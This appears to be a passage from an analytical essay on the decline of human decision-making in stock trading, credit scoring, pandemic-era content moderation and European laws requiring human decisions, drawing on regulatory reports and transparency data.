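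Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market access rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Besides paying a fine, Knight had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, including automatic links between its financial limits and its orders. The SEC also wanted better human procedures, such as having a second person check new code. But people would use these procedures before a trade or after a failure, because approving each order was no longer practical.

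### What people still decide

People in automated markets choose strategies, set limits and decide when to stop. According to the flash crash report, a customer with a large order chooses "how much human judgment is involved", and the mutual fund company chose very little. A specialist whom Beunza and Millo watched in 2009 had programmed his algorithm to buy when a price moved more than three dollars from its average, much as he used to do by instinct. In the flash crash, dealers' systems stopped automatically, and people decided whether to restart them.

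These decisions can matter more than any single trade, but oversight of them can also come to exist in name only. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. By mistake, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he did not notice. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had not considered what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned.

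### Speed or habituation?

Competition over speed, backed by regulation, explains the end of the trading floor better than habituation does. Traders were still protesting in 2006, after 30 years of working with electronic systems. The SEC's rule set a deadline that human auctions could not meet, and faster rivals took most of the exchange's business. Habituation may have helped earlier, since each step before 2000 left specialists in charge of every trade and so may have seemed harmless. Testing this would require evidence of what traders thought at the time.

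Markets are now too fast for people to approve trades, partly because regulators rewarded speed and exchanges competed to provide it. Until 2006, a typical NYSE order took about 10 seconds, and people could only just keep up. The change was a slippery slope in Volokh's sense, because each gain in speed made the next harder to refuse. It may also be hard to reverse. In 2026, the SEC reopened the 2005 rule that had favoured automatic quotes, but even repealing it would give traders no reason to go back to waiting for a specialist.

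## The historical record: credit scoring

Americans who applied for credit often could not tell whether a person or a formula had turned them down, while floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange in the same decades knew which decisions they were losing and could protest.

### The credit manager's judgment

Before credit scores, anyone who wanted a department store account or a personal loan had to meet the credit manager, who interviewed them to gauge their integrity. The historian Josh Lauer described these interviews in Marketplace's *Shelf Life* (2017). Managers also followed rules of thumb, which the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) compares to hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. A manager could refuse an applicant for failing one hurdle, without considering anything else, and two managers could weigh the same facts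 differently.

UnidosUS (2019), a Latino civil rights organisation, told Congress that this way of lending was subjective and discriminatory. Some of the discrimination was official policy. In 1974, Mr Brown, a retiree from New Jersey, wrote to Chemical Bank after it refused him a credit card. He had a retirement income of more than $14,000 a year, $50,000 in securities, a home he owned outright and a debt of $50. He wrote that the card mattered little to him, but that he minded the implication that he was unreliable.

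### How a scorecard works

A scorecard replaces the interview with a total of points for the applicant's answers. To build one, an analyst sorts a lender's old accounts into good and bad, then compares how often each answer on the application form appears in the two groups. The retailer Montgomery Ward gave Congress an example in 1975. If homeowners hold 90 per cent of the good accounts and 20 per cent of the bad ones, home ownership separates the groups well. If men hold 60 per cent of each, sex is useless as a predictor.

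The table converts Ward's figures and two invented questions into points. Each answer earns 20 × log₂(share of good accounts ÷ share of bad accounts), so every 20 points doubles the odds that an applicant will repay.

| Answer | Share of good accounts | Share of bad accounts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 90% | 20% | +43 |
| Does not own home | 10% | 80% | −60 |
| Has a telephone | 80% | 40% | +20 |
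| Has no telephone | 20% | 60% | −32 |
| Five years or more at address | 50% | 25% | +20 |
| Less than five years at address | 50% | 75% | −12 |
| Male | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Female | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Suppose a lender has had ten good accounts for each bad one. A tenant with a telephone who has lived at the same address for years scores −20, which halves the odds to 5 to 1. A homeowner who has just moved and has no telephone scores −1, so her odds stay at about 10 to 1. With a cut-off of −10, the lender refuses the tenant and accepts the homeowner. A credit manager whose rule was "no telephone, no loan" would have refused the homeowner.

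The example is simplified because it treats the answers as independent of one another. Fair Isaac, the company that first sold scorecards, used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best separates two groups.

People still made important choices in credit scoring. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes analysts deciding whether to count a borrower as "bad" after one missed payment or after three months without paying anything. Managers then set the cut-off score, and the clerk who met the applicant only added up the points.

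Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in California in 1956. They explained their idea in letters to fifty large lenders and got one reply, from a finance company in St Louis. Fair Isaac delivered the first scorecards to that company in 1958 and had a system for the lender's 800 offices by 1960. Each lender needed its own scorecard, built from its own records at a cost of about $32,000. Credit managers took longer to persuade. Fortney, a lawyer who worked for the retailer J.C. Penney, recalled Fair Isaac's representatives in 1977 trying to convince "very skeptical, experienced" managers that a statistical model could predict risk better than they could.

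### Congress and the right to individual treatment

In 1974, Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Leonor Sullivan, who had presented the proposal for a House subcommittee, said it required lenders to judge applicants on their own creditworthiness, "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". On that reading, credit scoring would have been illegal, because a score is such a statistic. The US Commission on Civil Rights also advised lenders against using statistical findings to judge applicants. Its chairman, Arthur Flemming, told Congress in 1975 that lenders should treat older people as individuals even if a study showed that their group was slightly riskier.

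Sullivan and Flemming were asking for individual treatment, which a human decision does not guarantee. A manager who refused everyone over 65, for example, treated nobody as an individual. Montgomery Ward used this point to defend scoring. Its system weighed about twelve facts, none of which could decide the outcome alone, whereas credit managers had traditionally "blackballed" whole groups.

But a formula could also include prejudice. A Federal Trade Commission official told the 1975 hearings that a large finance company's point system might give a white applicant seven points for race, a Hispanic applicant four and a black applicant none. The company, Household Finance, replied that this was an experimental guide it had dropped in 1970.

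Congress regulated scoring formulas in 1976, when it extended the ban on credit discrimination to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. It still allowed lenders to score applicants by age if their system was statistically sound, according to White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). The Federal Reserve then had to define a sound system. Its draft rule, in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), called for proper sampling and a statistically significant relation to credit risk. Under the draft, a lender that gave the most points for age to applicants aged 55 to 60 would have had to give a 65-year-old at least as many.

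The draft also adopted an "effects test" from employment law. Even if a lender used only permitted information, it could break the law by shutting out a substantial part of a protected group. The lender could defend itself by proving that the information was clearly related to creditworthiness, unless a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

These rules did not require lenders to adopt scoring, but they gave them a reason to, because a lender can more easily prove that it applied a formula consistently than that its managers judged fairly. In 1976, the American Bankers Association's magazine warned that subjective judgments were "invitations to costly lawsuits" and urged banks with many consumer loans to start scoring. Fortney remembered Fair Isaac selling its product partly as a way to comply with the law. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report found that most of the largest banks,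 finance companies and card issuers used scoring by the end of the 1970s. The law's supporters had wanted lenders to look at the individual, but it helped spread a method that compares people in groups.

The dispute soon moved to what information a formula could use. In April 1979, the Federal Reserve asked for comments on how its anti-discrimination rules should apply to certain scoring systems (*Regulation B amended to clarify definition of creditor*, 1979). That June, Bill Fair told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that scoring systems already helped with 20 to 30 per cent of decisions on credit applications (*Credit card redlining*, 1979). Senator Levin asked whether lenders should be allowed to consider race, and Fair answered, "That is correct." Fair thought lenders should be free to use any fact that predicted repayment. He argued that if Congress wanted to help a group, it should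 openly set a higher acceptance rate for that group.

By then, regulators were challenging individual scoring factors. The Department of Justice (1980) reported that Montgomery Ward, which had defended scoring before Congress, had agreed in a settlement to pay $175,000, stop using postal codes and give rejected applicants proper reasons. The department also filed a brief in a lawsuit by a white woman who claimed that the oil company Amoco's use of postal codes discriminated by race.

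Within about five years, the main argument had moved from whether lenders could judge people by statistics to which statistics they could use. This shift can be explained without habituation, because Congress had settled the first question by law and left lenders and civil rights groups to fight over the second. The two arguments also overlapped, since a national commission had praised scoring for its accuracy in 1972, before the hearings began.

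### From one lender's scorecard to a general score

Under the early system, a person had no single credit score, and the same applicant could fail one lender's scorecard and pass another's. Poon traces the change to the 1980s, when Fair Isaac began building scorecards from the records of credit bureaus, firms that collect repayment histories from many lenders. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* reports that Fair Isaac released a general score that any lender could buy in 1989, and that the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted scores in 1995. Because these companies buy home loans from lenders nationwide, their choice affected lenders that might have preferred their own methods. American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Accents the Positive of Credit Scoring* reported that some lenders feared scoring could backfire.

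When lenders share a credit score, an applicant wrongly refused by one is more likely to be refused by the others. Suppose each of five lenders has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good applicant. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse about 3 good applicants in 10,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse 2,000. Real lenders use different cut-offs and consider other facts, so the actual effect is smaller.

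The change in data also removed some of the grounds for complaint. Early systems used whatever predicted repayment. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, argued that point scoring could be objective and still discriminate arbitrarily. One system counted the first letter of the applicant's surname, according to a 1982 article that Sovern quotes in *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?* A record of unpaid debts is much easier to defend. Weinberg (2024), in *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity*, finds that lenders dropped the older kind of scoring by the early 1990s for economic reasons. The protests therefore faded partly because lenders had stopped the practice people objected to.

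Scoring also spread beyond lending. In 1981, *Reducing Uncollectible Revenue from Residential Telephone Customers* described rules that the Bell telephone companies had developed to decide which of their 12 million new customers a year should pay a deposit. The companies expected the rules to cut bad debts by $137 million a year. Insurers later used credit records to set prices and landlords used them to choose tenants, while employers generally saw an applicant's credit report without a score. Kiviat (2019) traces this spread. A score designed to predict loan repayment needs new evidence before it can be used to predict car accidents or job performance.

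### Did scoring make lending fairer and wider?

The best evidence that scoring widened lending is its effect on lenders' costs. The Federal Reserve explained in a 2007 report that a scoring system is expensive to build but costs little more to apply to a few million cases than to a few hundred. It concluded that without scoring, lenders could probably not have offered large numbers of small loans at 2007 rates. In the 1990s, scoring also let mortgage lenders compete far from their branches. Wider lending does not always benefit borrowers, and it cannot all be attributed to scoring, because computing became cheaper and credit bureaus grew in the same years.

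The effect on discrimination is harder to measure. A bureau score does not include race or sex, and a lender that relies on it leaves a prejudiced loan officer less to decide. In about 1970, a Household Finance manager told Earl Isaac that black customers repaid less reliably than otherwise similar white customers. Isaac's team built scorecards with and without race, and the two kinds performed equally well.

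The test has two weaknesses. First, its data came only from people whom Household had already accepted. If its staff had held black applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans would have been unusually good risks, and the data could not show how the rejected applicants would have repaid. Second, race predicted repayment when the team looked at it alone but added almost nothing once the other facts were in the model, which may mean that those facts carried much of the same information. Removing race from a formula therefore does not guarantee that the formula treats races equally.

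In 1995, Fair Isaac's lawyer Peter McCorkell wrote that nobody should expect equal approval rates while income, property, employment and education remained unequal. Rice and Swesnik (2014) reply that some of this inequality comes from earlier lending discrimination, including government maps from the 1930s that marked black neighbourhoods as high risk. They also argue that some of the factors in credit scores predict risk poorly. If they are right, lenders could make scores both fairer and more accurate. But when a factor predicts well and also reflects past discrimination, lenders have to choose between fairness and accuracy.

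Outsiders have had trouble testing commercial credit scores for unequal effects because they would need the model's weights and the sample used to build it, with each person's race and sex added. Federal Reserve staff knew of no commercial model for which such data were available, so they studied a model of their own.

Errors in credit records are another problem, and the 2007 report noted that studies differed considerably on how common they were. According to the report, credit bureaus received more than 4.5 billion items of information a month. If only one item in a thousand were wrong, the records would gain 4.5 million new errors each month. The report added that a loan officer who reads an application can notice a mistake, whereas a scoring system cannot.

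Some people have no score. American Banker noted that many people on low incomes had reliably repaid relatives or paid utility bills, but that credit reports left this out. Before credit scoring, a credit manager could have asked such applicants to show their bills. The law article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* proposes that lenders presume them creditworthy.

### Machine learning and the missing override rate

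Newer lenders try to reach people without credit scores by using machine learning on other kinds of data. The IMF's *“Datafied” Lending* (2021) argues that this can widen access and reduce direct discrimination by loan officers. It cites World Bank figures showing that more than 90 per cent of people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa lack formal credit. Weinberg is more worried because some of the new models use education, shopping habits or telephone patterns, which he sees as a return to the scoring of the 1970s, with the same risk of arbitrary results.

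Lenders seldom publish how often their staff overrule these models, so outsiders know little about how much effective authority loan officers still have. US rules don't help much, because they class any system for evaluating applicants as "judgmental" unless it passes four tests of statistical soundness (Federal Reserve, 2010). A loan officer who follows a score almost every time can therefore fall in the same legal category as one who never looks at it.

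Even a published override rate would be hard to interpret, because overriding a score carries a legal risk. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, advised that when scores were the sole basis for lending, giving two applicants with different scores different results was not unequal treatment. If a loan officer makes an exception for one of them, the lender has to explain why. She may therefore follow a score she thinks is wrong to avoid that risk, rather than out of trust or habit. For large business loans, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's 2007 report found that human judgment was still the only practical method, since such loans are few and each is unusual.

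The dispute about fairness continues. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now oversees the equal-credit rules, proposed to drop liability for disparate impact, the unequal effects that the 1976 test covered. Fair-housing and consumer groups objected in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that this would overturn five decades of interpretation. Neither position would return lending decisions to a human credit manager. The older question of whether a formula may decide at all has remained more active in Europe, where the EU's highest court ruled on the German SCHUFA score in 2023.

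### Did consumers accept it?

The fact that Americans kept borrowing as credit scoring spread is weak evidence that they accepted it. With bureau data, lenders could score people who had never applied and mail them offers. In 2000, most Americans did not know their score and had no reasonable way to obtain it, according to a US House of Representatives hearing that year. Credit bureaus could also forbid lenders to reveal scores, and *Senate Takes Another Crack at Credit Scoring Legislation* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2001) describes a bill by which senators tried to stop this. By 2003, lenders used scores in most consumer credit decisions, as Fair Isaac's St. John (2003) told the Senate in *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*.

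Borrowers also had fewer lenders to turn to if they wanted a person to judge their application. Small lenders that could not afford their own scorecard had continued to rely on a credit manager's judgment, but they could afford a general credit score. Some applicants probably preferred scoring, especially those whom a credit manager would have turned away on sight. But few could choose between the two methods, so their behaviour is not evidence of which they preferred.

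People did object when they learned why a lender had refused them. Once lenders had to give reasons for a refusal, they began sending rejection notices that cited the applicant's address. The bill discussed at the 1979 hearings came after these notices and sought to stop card issuers from judging applicants by where they lived.

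## A natural experiment: content moderation during and after the pandemic

In March 2020, social media companies sent many of their content moderators home because of COVID-19 and let software remove posts that a person would previously have checked. They handed over a large number of decisions within days, whereas aviation, share trading and lending took decades to automate. The software was no better than it had been a week earlier, and nobody had had time to get used to its new role.

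### How people and software divided the work

Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they also use classifiers, programs that learn from moderators' past decisions to identify posts likely to break a rule. At YouTube, classifiers flagged suspicious videos and sent them to more than 10,000 human moderators "for a definitive ruling" (Tubefilter, 2020).

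The moderators often disagreed with the software. They cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020, so if "millions" means at least two million, moderators were rejecting at least about a quarter of the software's flags. Some removals involved no human review. For example, YouTube had long used software to remove copies of known child abuse videos automatically.

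Before the pandemic, software was already the first to detect most of the videos YouTube removed. YouTube (2018) reported that machines first detected 81 per cent of the 7.8 million videos it removed between July and September 2018. For the second quarter of 2019, it reported a share of more than 87 per cent of 9 million. These percentages measure only detection, so they do not show how often software made the decision to remove a video.

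### What the companies announced

On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that its automated systems would temporarily "start removing some content without human review". It warned that the systems would take down some videos that broke no rule and that appeals would take longer. Google, YouTube's parent company, admitted in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that these systems were "not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers. Twitter said its systems could "lack the context that our teams bring", according to ITPro's *Coronavirus forces social media to rely heavily on AI moderation*.

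Facebook was less consistent. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* quotes Facebook's warning that "we expect to make more mistakes", but *Coronavirus and the frailness of platform governance* quotes another Facebook statement saying the change shouldn't affect users "in any noticeable way".

YouTube and Twitter still limited the penalties that software could impose alone. YouTube said it would not issue strikes, which can eventually lead to a channel's closure, for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. Twitter promised not to permanently suspend any account based only on an automated decision. Facebook let users say that they disagreed with a removal but, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS (2020), added that "we likely won't review content a second time".

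### YouTube removed too much, Facebook too little

With few reviewers, YouTube chose to let its software remove more, accepting more mistakes, rather than remove only what people had time to check. The 2020 figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The last column shows a later quarter, from Google's *Transparency Report* as displayed in March 2025.

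| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 8 |

Comparing the spring of 2020 with the first quarter of that year exaggerates the rise in removals, because YouTube removed unusually few videos in the first quarter. It removed only about 25% more videos in the spring of 2020 than in the spring of 2019. Removals rose most for violent extremism and child safety, where they more than tripled because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

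The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum count of the mistaken removals. Owners appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals, and people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case, so the 50 per cent success rate cannot be applied to the removals that nobody appealed.

YouTube had knowingly accepted more mistakes, so reviewers who were still examining appeals should have reinstated a larger share of the videos. That share rose from about a quarter to half, so they were evidently still examining them. However, YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals, and three months may be too short for habituation to set in.

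Facebook's results varied by category. The table takes one figure from the Denbighshire Free Press and the rest from two reports by Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity: *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
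| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |

Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury. When those reviewers left, enforcement against such posts fell by 79 per cent on Instagram and from 1.7 million posts to 911,000 on Facebook itself. Enforcement against hate speech, which depended more on software, more than doubled. Without enough reviewers, YouTube users lost videos that had broken no rule, while more posts about self-harm probably stayed up on Facebook's platforms.

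The missing reviewers don't explain all of this. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019. At that rate it would have passed 4 million by mid-March 2020, before most reviewers went home, but it reached only 1.7 million in the whole quarter. Something else must have caused most of that earlier fall. Rosen also attributed part of the rise in hate speech removals to better software for English and to new automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, some of which was in place before April.

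It is also unclear how many of the extra hate speech removals were correct. Facebook could not always offer appeals in the spring of 2020, so it has no figure comparable to YouTube's reinstatement rate. A company that suspends appeals also loses its best source of information about its mistakes when it expects to make more of them.

Taking people out of moderation can erode the human skills that concerned Bainbridge, and it can also make the software worse over time. In February 2021, Facebook's content policy manager Varun Reddy told reporters that the software learns from human moderators' decisions, and that having fewer of those decisions had changed "how effective the AI is over time" (Quartz).

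### What the sudden change can establish

When human review shrinks gradually, the cause may be better software, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In March 2020, human review shrank suddenly because of the pandemic. Classifiers had not suddenly become accurate enough to work alone, and the companies said so publicly. If removals and errors changed sharply from one quarter to the next, the most likely cause is the loss of reviewers. Facebook's content categories also allow a rough comparison, since enforcement should have suffered most in those that depended most on human reviewers, and it did.

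It was still an untidy experiment. All the large platforms lost reviewers at the same time, leaving no unaffected company to compare them with. Users' behaviour changed as well. Spokane Public Radio (2020) reported that the volume of content to review was soaring as platforms cracked down on misinformation about the pandemic. YouTube reduced human review and changed how readily its software removed videos at the same time, so its figures show the combined effect.

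The episode shows that a company can set aside human review without gradual habituation. YouTube switched in one step from reviewing content before removal to removing some of it without review. It announced the change in advance and called it temporary. Habituation could only have mattered afterwards, by making the temporary measure seem acceptable as a permanent one.

### What came back and what stayed

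Some human review returned quickly. By August 2020, Facebook had many reviewers working from home and a smaller number in offices. In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers after the record number of removals (Tubefilter, *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, 2020). In November, Facebook's contractor CPL was requiring moderators to work in its offices, saying the work "cannot be carried out from home" (Michigan Public, 2020). Enforcement against self-harm posts on Instagram had returned to its earlier level by the third quarter.

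This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that delegation only moves in one direction. The companies had called the change temporary, its drawbacks appeared in published figures within months, and the companies reversed part of it. YouTube's appeals made mistakes easier to see than they were in most automated credit or trading decisions.

But YouTube did not fully return to its earlier system. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), its software sends suspicious videos for human review and "in some cases" removes or restricts them itself, or applies a strike to a channel. Moderators "may" then review a video to confirm the decision. In March 2020 YouTube had described removal without review as an emergency measure, and five years later it was an ordinary part of the process. In June 2025 YouTube had the equivalent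 of just over 8,600 full-time moderators, fewer than the 10,000 reported before the pandemic, although the two counts may not cover the same people.

When software removes a video on its own, a person now reviews the removal only if the owner appeals. The later column of the YouTube table suggests that this arrangement works better than it did in 2020. Reinstatements fell from 14 per 1,000 removals to 8, close to the level before the pandemic, even though owners appealed a larger share of removals. Either better software or stricter reviewers would explain the drop. Stricter reviewers can't be ruled out, because the figures include no independent check of their decisions.

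### How much moderation is automated?

The European Union has tried to answer this question by law. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a reason for each decision to restrict their content and to send a copy of that reason to a public database. The European Commission opened the database on 25 September 2023, and each entry records whether software found the content and whether software made the decision.

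| Period | Automated share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | 81% | YouTube removals that software detected first |
| April–June 2019 | 87% | The same |
| April–June 2020 | 95% | The same |
| Quarter displayed in March 2025 | 96.5% | The same |
| July–December 2025 | 91% | TikTok's decisions in the EU database that were fully automated |
| Six months to early September 2026 | 43% | Fully automated decisions by all platforms in the EU database |

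The 2020 figure comes from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). TikTok's figure comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The last figure comes from the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which then covered 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms.

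The 91 and 43 per cent figures cover different companies, so the drop does not mean that automation declined. Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping alone accounts for most of the database's entries, mainly through product listings it has taken down. Eight large social media platforms supplied only 23.8 per cent of the entries in the database's first months, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

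Some platforms' entries are also hard to believe. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries for the second half of 2025 with the reports the same companies must publish every six months. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation, yet marked 99 per cent of its database decisions as only partly automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but dated practically all of them to the day the user posted the content, which the researchers call implausible. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the mismatches at Facebook, Instagram and X, so the companies had had time to correct them.

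A regulator therefore cannot use the database to find out how often a person at Facebook makes the final decision, even though the law created it partly to answer such questions. The information may be missing because different teams use different definitions. But the gap means human review at these companies could decline substantially without changing any published figure.

The data occasionally show people doing more of the work. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion decisions that eight platforms made between March and October 2024. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted on an unusually large number of comments containing election misinformation, some of them weeks old, and relied on automation less than usual. One would expect this if a company kept people for the difficult cases.

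If the companies' own accuracy figures are right, they would justify a good deal of trust in the software. TikTok reported that 97.6 per cent of the content its systems flagged did break a rule, and that they caught 93.8 per cent of all rule-breaking content. Facebook's figures were 96 and 52 per cent. But TikTok recorded 169 million moderation decisions on its own initiative in six months, so even a 2.4 per cent error rate would mean about 4 million mistakes.

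### The right to a human decision on a complaint

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and to decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. In March 2020, Facebook said it probably wouldn't review disputed content a second time, a position that would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Unlike broader legal limits on automated decisions, Article 20 lets platforms automate the first decision and requires a person only when they decide a complaint.

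How much the right to human review protects users depends on how many of them appeal. In the first half of 2025, sellers and other account owners in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07 per cent of Google Shopping's automated decisions, so the right made no difference to the rest. Google reversed its decision in 71 per cent of the appeals it closed. On YouTube, reviewers reversed 56 per cent of the decisions they either upheld or reversed, but Google notes that most of those reversals concerned limits on advertising income, which it expects to correct often.

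The right also does little for users if complaining is difficult. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

Users can then go to an independent dispute body, but its verdicts do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies ruled on the merits of 12 complaints about YouTube and found against the company in all of them. Google reported that it implemented none of the verdicts. Twelve cases are too few to judge YouTube's moderation by, but they clearly show that people can have the formal right to review a decision without the power to change it.

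### Recent steps in both directions

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would limit its automated searches to serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious ones, it would wait for a user to report a post. It said its systems had been making too many mistakes. The change reduced the software's role without giving the decisions back to moderators. Meta would make fewer decisions, since in many cases nobody would examine the post.

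Other changes have reduced the human role. In August 2025, TikTok told several hundred trust and safety staff in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it moved more of the work to AI. The same year, a contractor in Barcelona laid off about 2,000 people who had moderated Meta's platforms. The Barcelona layoffs don't prove that software took over the work, because companies also move moderation to cheaper places. Automation is a more convincing explanation in TikTok's case, because software was already making 91 per cent of its recorded decisions in the EU.

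### Did the emergency cause the lasting change?

If the pandemic caused the lasting change, automation should have jumped above its earlier trend in 2020 and stayed above it. If the pandemic only brought forward a change the companies were already planning, later figures should be close to that trend.

YouTube's detection figures support the second explanation. The share of removed videos that software found first rose by 6 percentage points in the three quarters to the spring of 2019. At that pace, it would have reached 95 per cent in the spring of 2020, the figure YouTube reported. Two earlier figures are a weak basis for a trend, and growth normally slows as a share approaches 100 per cent. If the share that people found first had kept shrinking by the same proportion each quarter, software's share would have reached 92 per cent. Either way, the pandemic added little or nothing to automated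 detection. The second explanation also fits the companies' stated intentions, because they had been saying for years that they wanted computers to do more of this work, according to Spokane Public Radio.

The pandemic changed who made the final decision, which matters more here than how content was detected. YouTube's quarterly figures do not measure this change. The EU database does record who decides, but it opened three and a half years later. The emergency may have had a lasting effect on how those decisions are made, because it let companies try removal without human review on a very large scale when users were likely to forgive mistakes. Companies would also have learned which categories of content could do without human reviewers. There is no direct evidence that the trial or its lessons influenced later decisions.

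The better explanation is that the pandemic accelerated an existing plan. This accounts for the rising use of software before 2020, the companies' stated wishes, and the partial return of reviewers once they could work again. It also fits the differences between categories, since companies went back to people where the software had done badly. Habituation isn't needed to explain these changes, though it may have made the shift to software easier to keep. Testing that would require evidence of whether users and moderators came to see removal without human review as normal, but the transparency reports count decisions and contain no data on attitudes.

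## The evidence of legal texts: rules that required a human decision

Laws are better evidence of what people expect than transparency reports are, because a parliament that requires a human decision records the norm of human authority in exact, dated wording. Later versions show when lawmakers strengthened or weakened it. But a statute can only give people formal authority, so evidence of how they used it has to come from court cases and inquiries.

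### Forty years of European wording

In January 1978, France passed a law on data processing, files and freedoms. Its second article barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision, so a bank could consult a score as long as it also took something else into account.

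The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a ban on purely automated decisions to all member states. When the European Commission revised its draft in 1992, it warned that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and so abdicate responsibility. The final wording did little to prevent this, since a person who always deferred to the computer could still count as having made the decision.

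Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced this rule in May 2018. The table compares these texts with two later ones.

| Text | Decisions it covers | When a machine may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Judgments of a person's behaviour that rest on an automated profile | Never |
| EU directive, 1995 | Decisions with significant effects that rest on an automated evaluation of the person | In the course of a contract, or under a law, usually with safeguards |
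| GDPR, 2018 | All decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or with explicit consent |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | As in the GDPR | As in the GDPR, but the contract exception applies even if a person could decide |
| UK, 2026 | As in the GDPR | Generally, with safeguards; only on narrow conditions if the decision uses sensitive data |

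The GDPR loosened the earlier wording in some ways and tightened it in others. It added consent as an exception, but narrowed the contract exception from decisions taken "in the course of" a contract to those "necessary" for one. It also gave people affected by a decision under either exception a right to human intervention. Lawmakers made these changes while automated scoring and screening were spreading.

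In 2017, France's data protection authority enforced the country's ban on decisions made solely by algorithm, ordering the higher education ministry to stop allocating university places that way. The ministry replaced its national admissions system with one in which university committees examine applications. Less than a year after the order, in June 2018, parliament relaxed the ban, allowing public bodies to take individual decisions entirely by algorithm if they used no sensitive data and could explain in detail how the algorithm worked. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law but ruled out relying solely on algorithms that rewrite their own rules without the public body's control.

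### When does a human reviewer count?

Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision legally counts as automated. The test requires authority in practice as well as on paper, which is hard for an outsider to judge because a low override rate does not prove carelessness.

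The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have rights only against the bank, which could not explain how the credit bureau had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition,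 which applies even if nobody objects.

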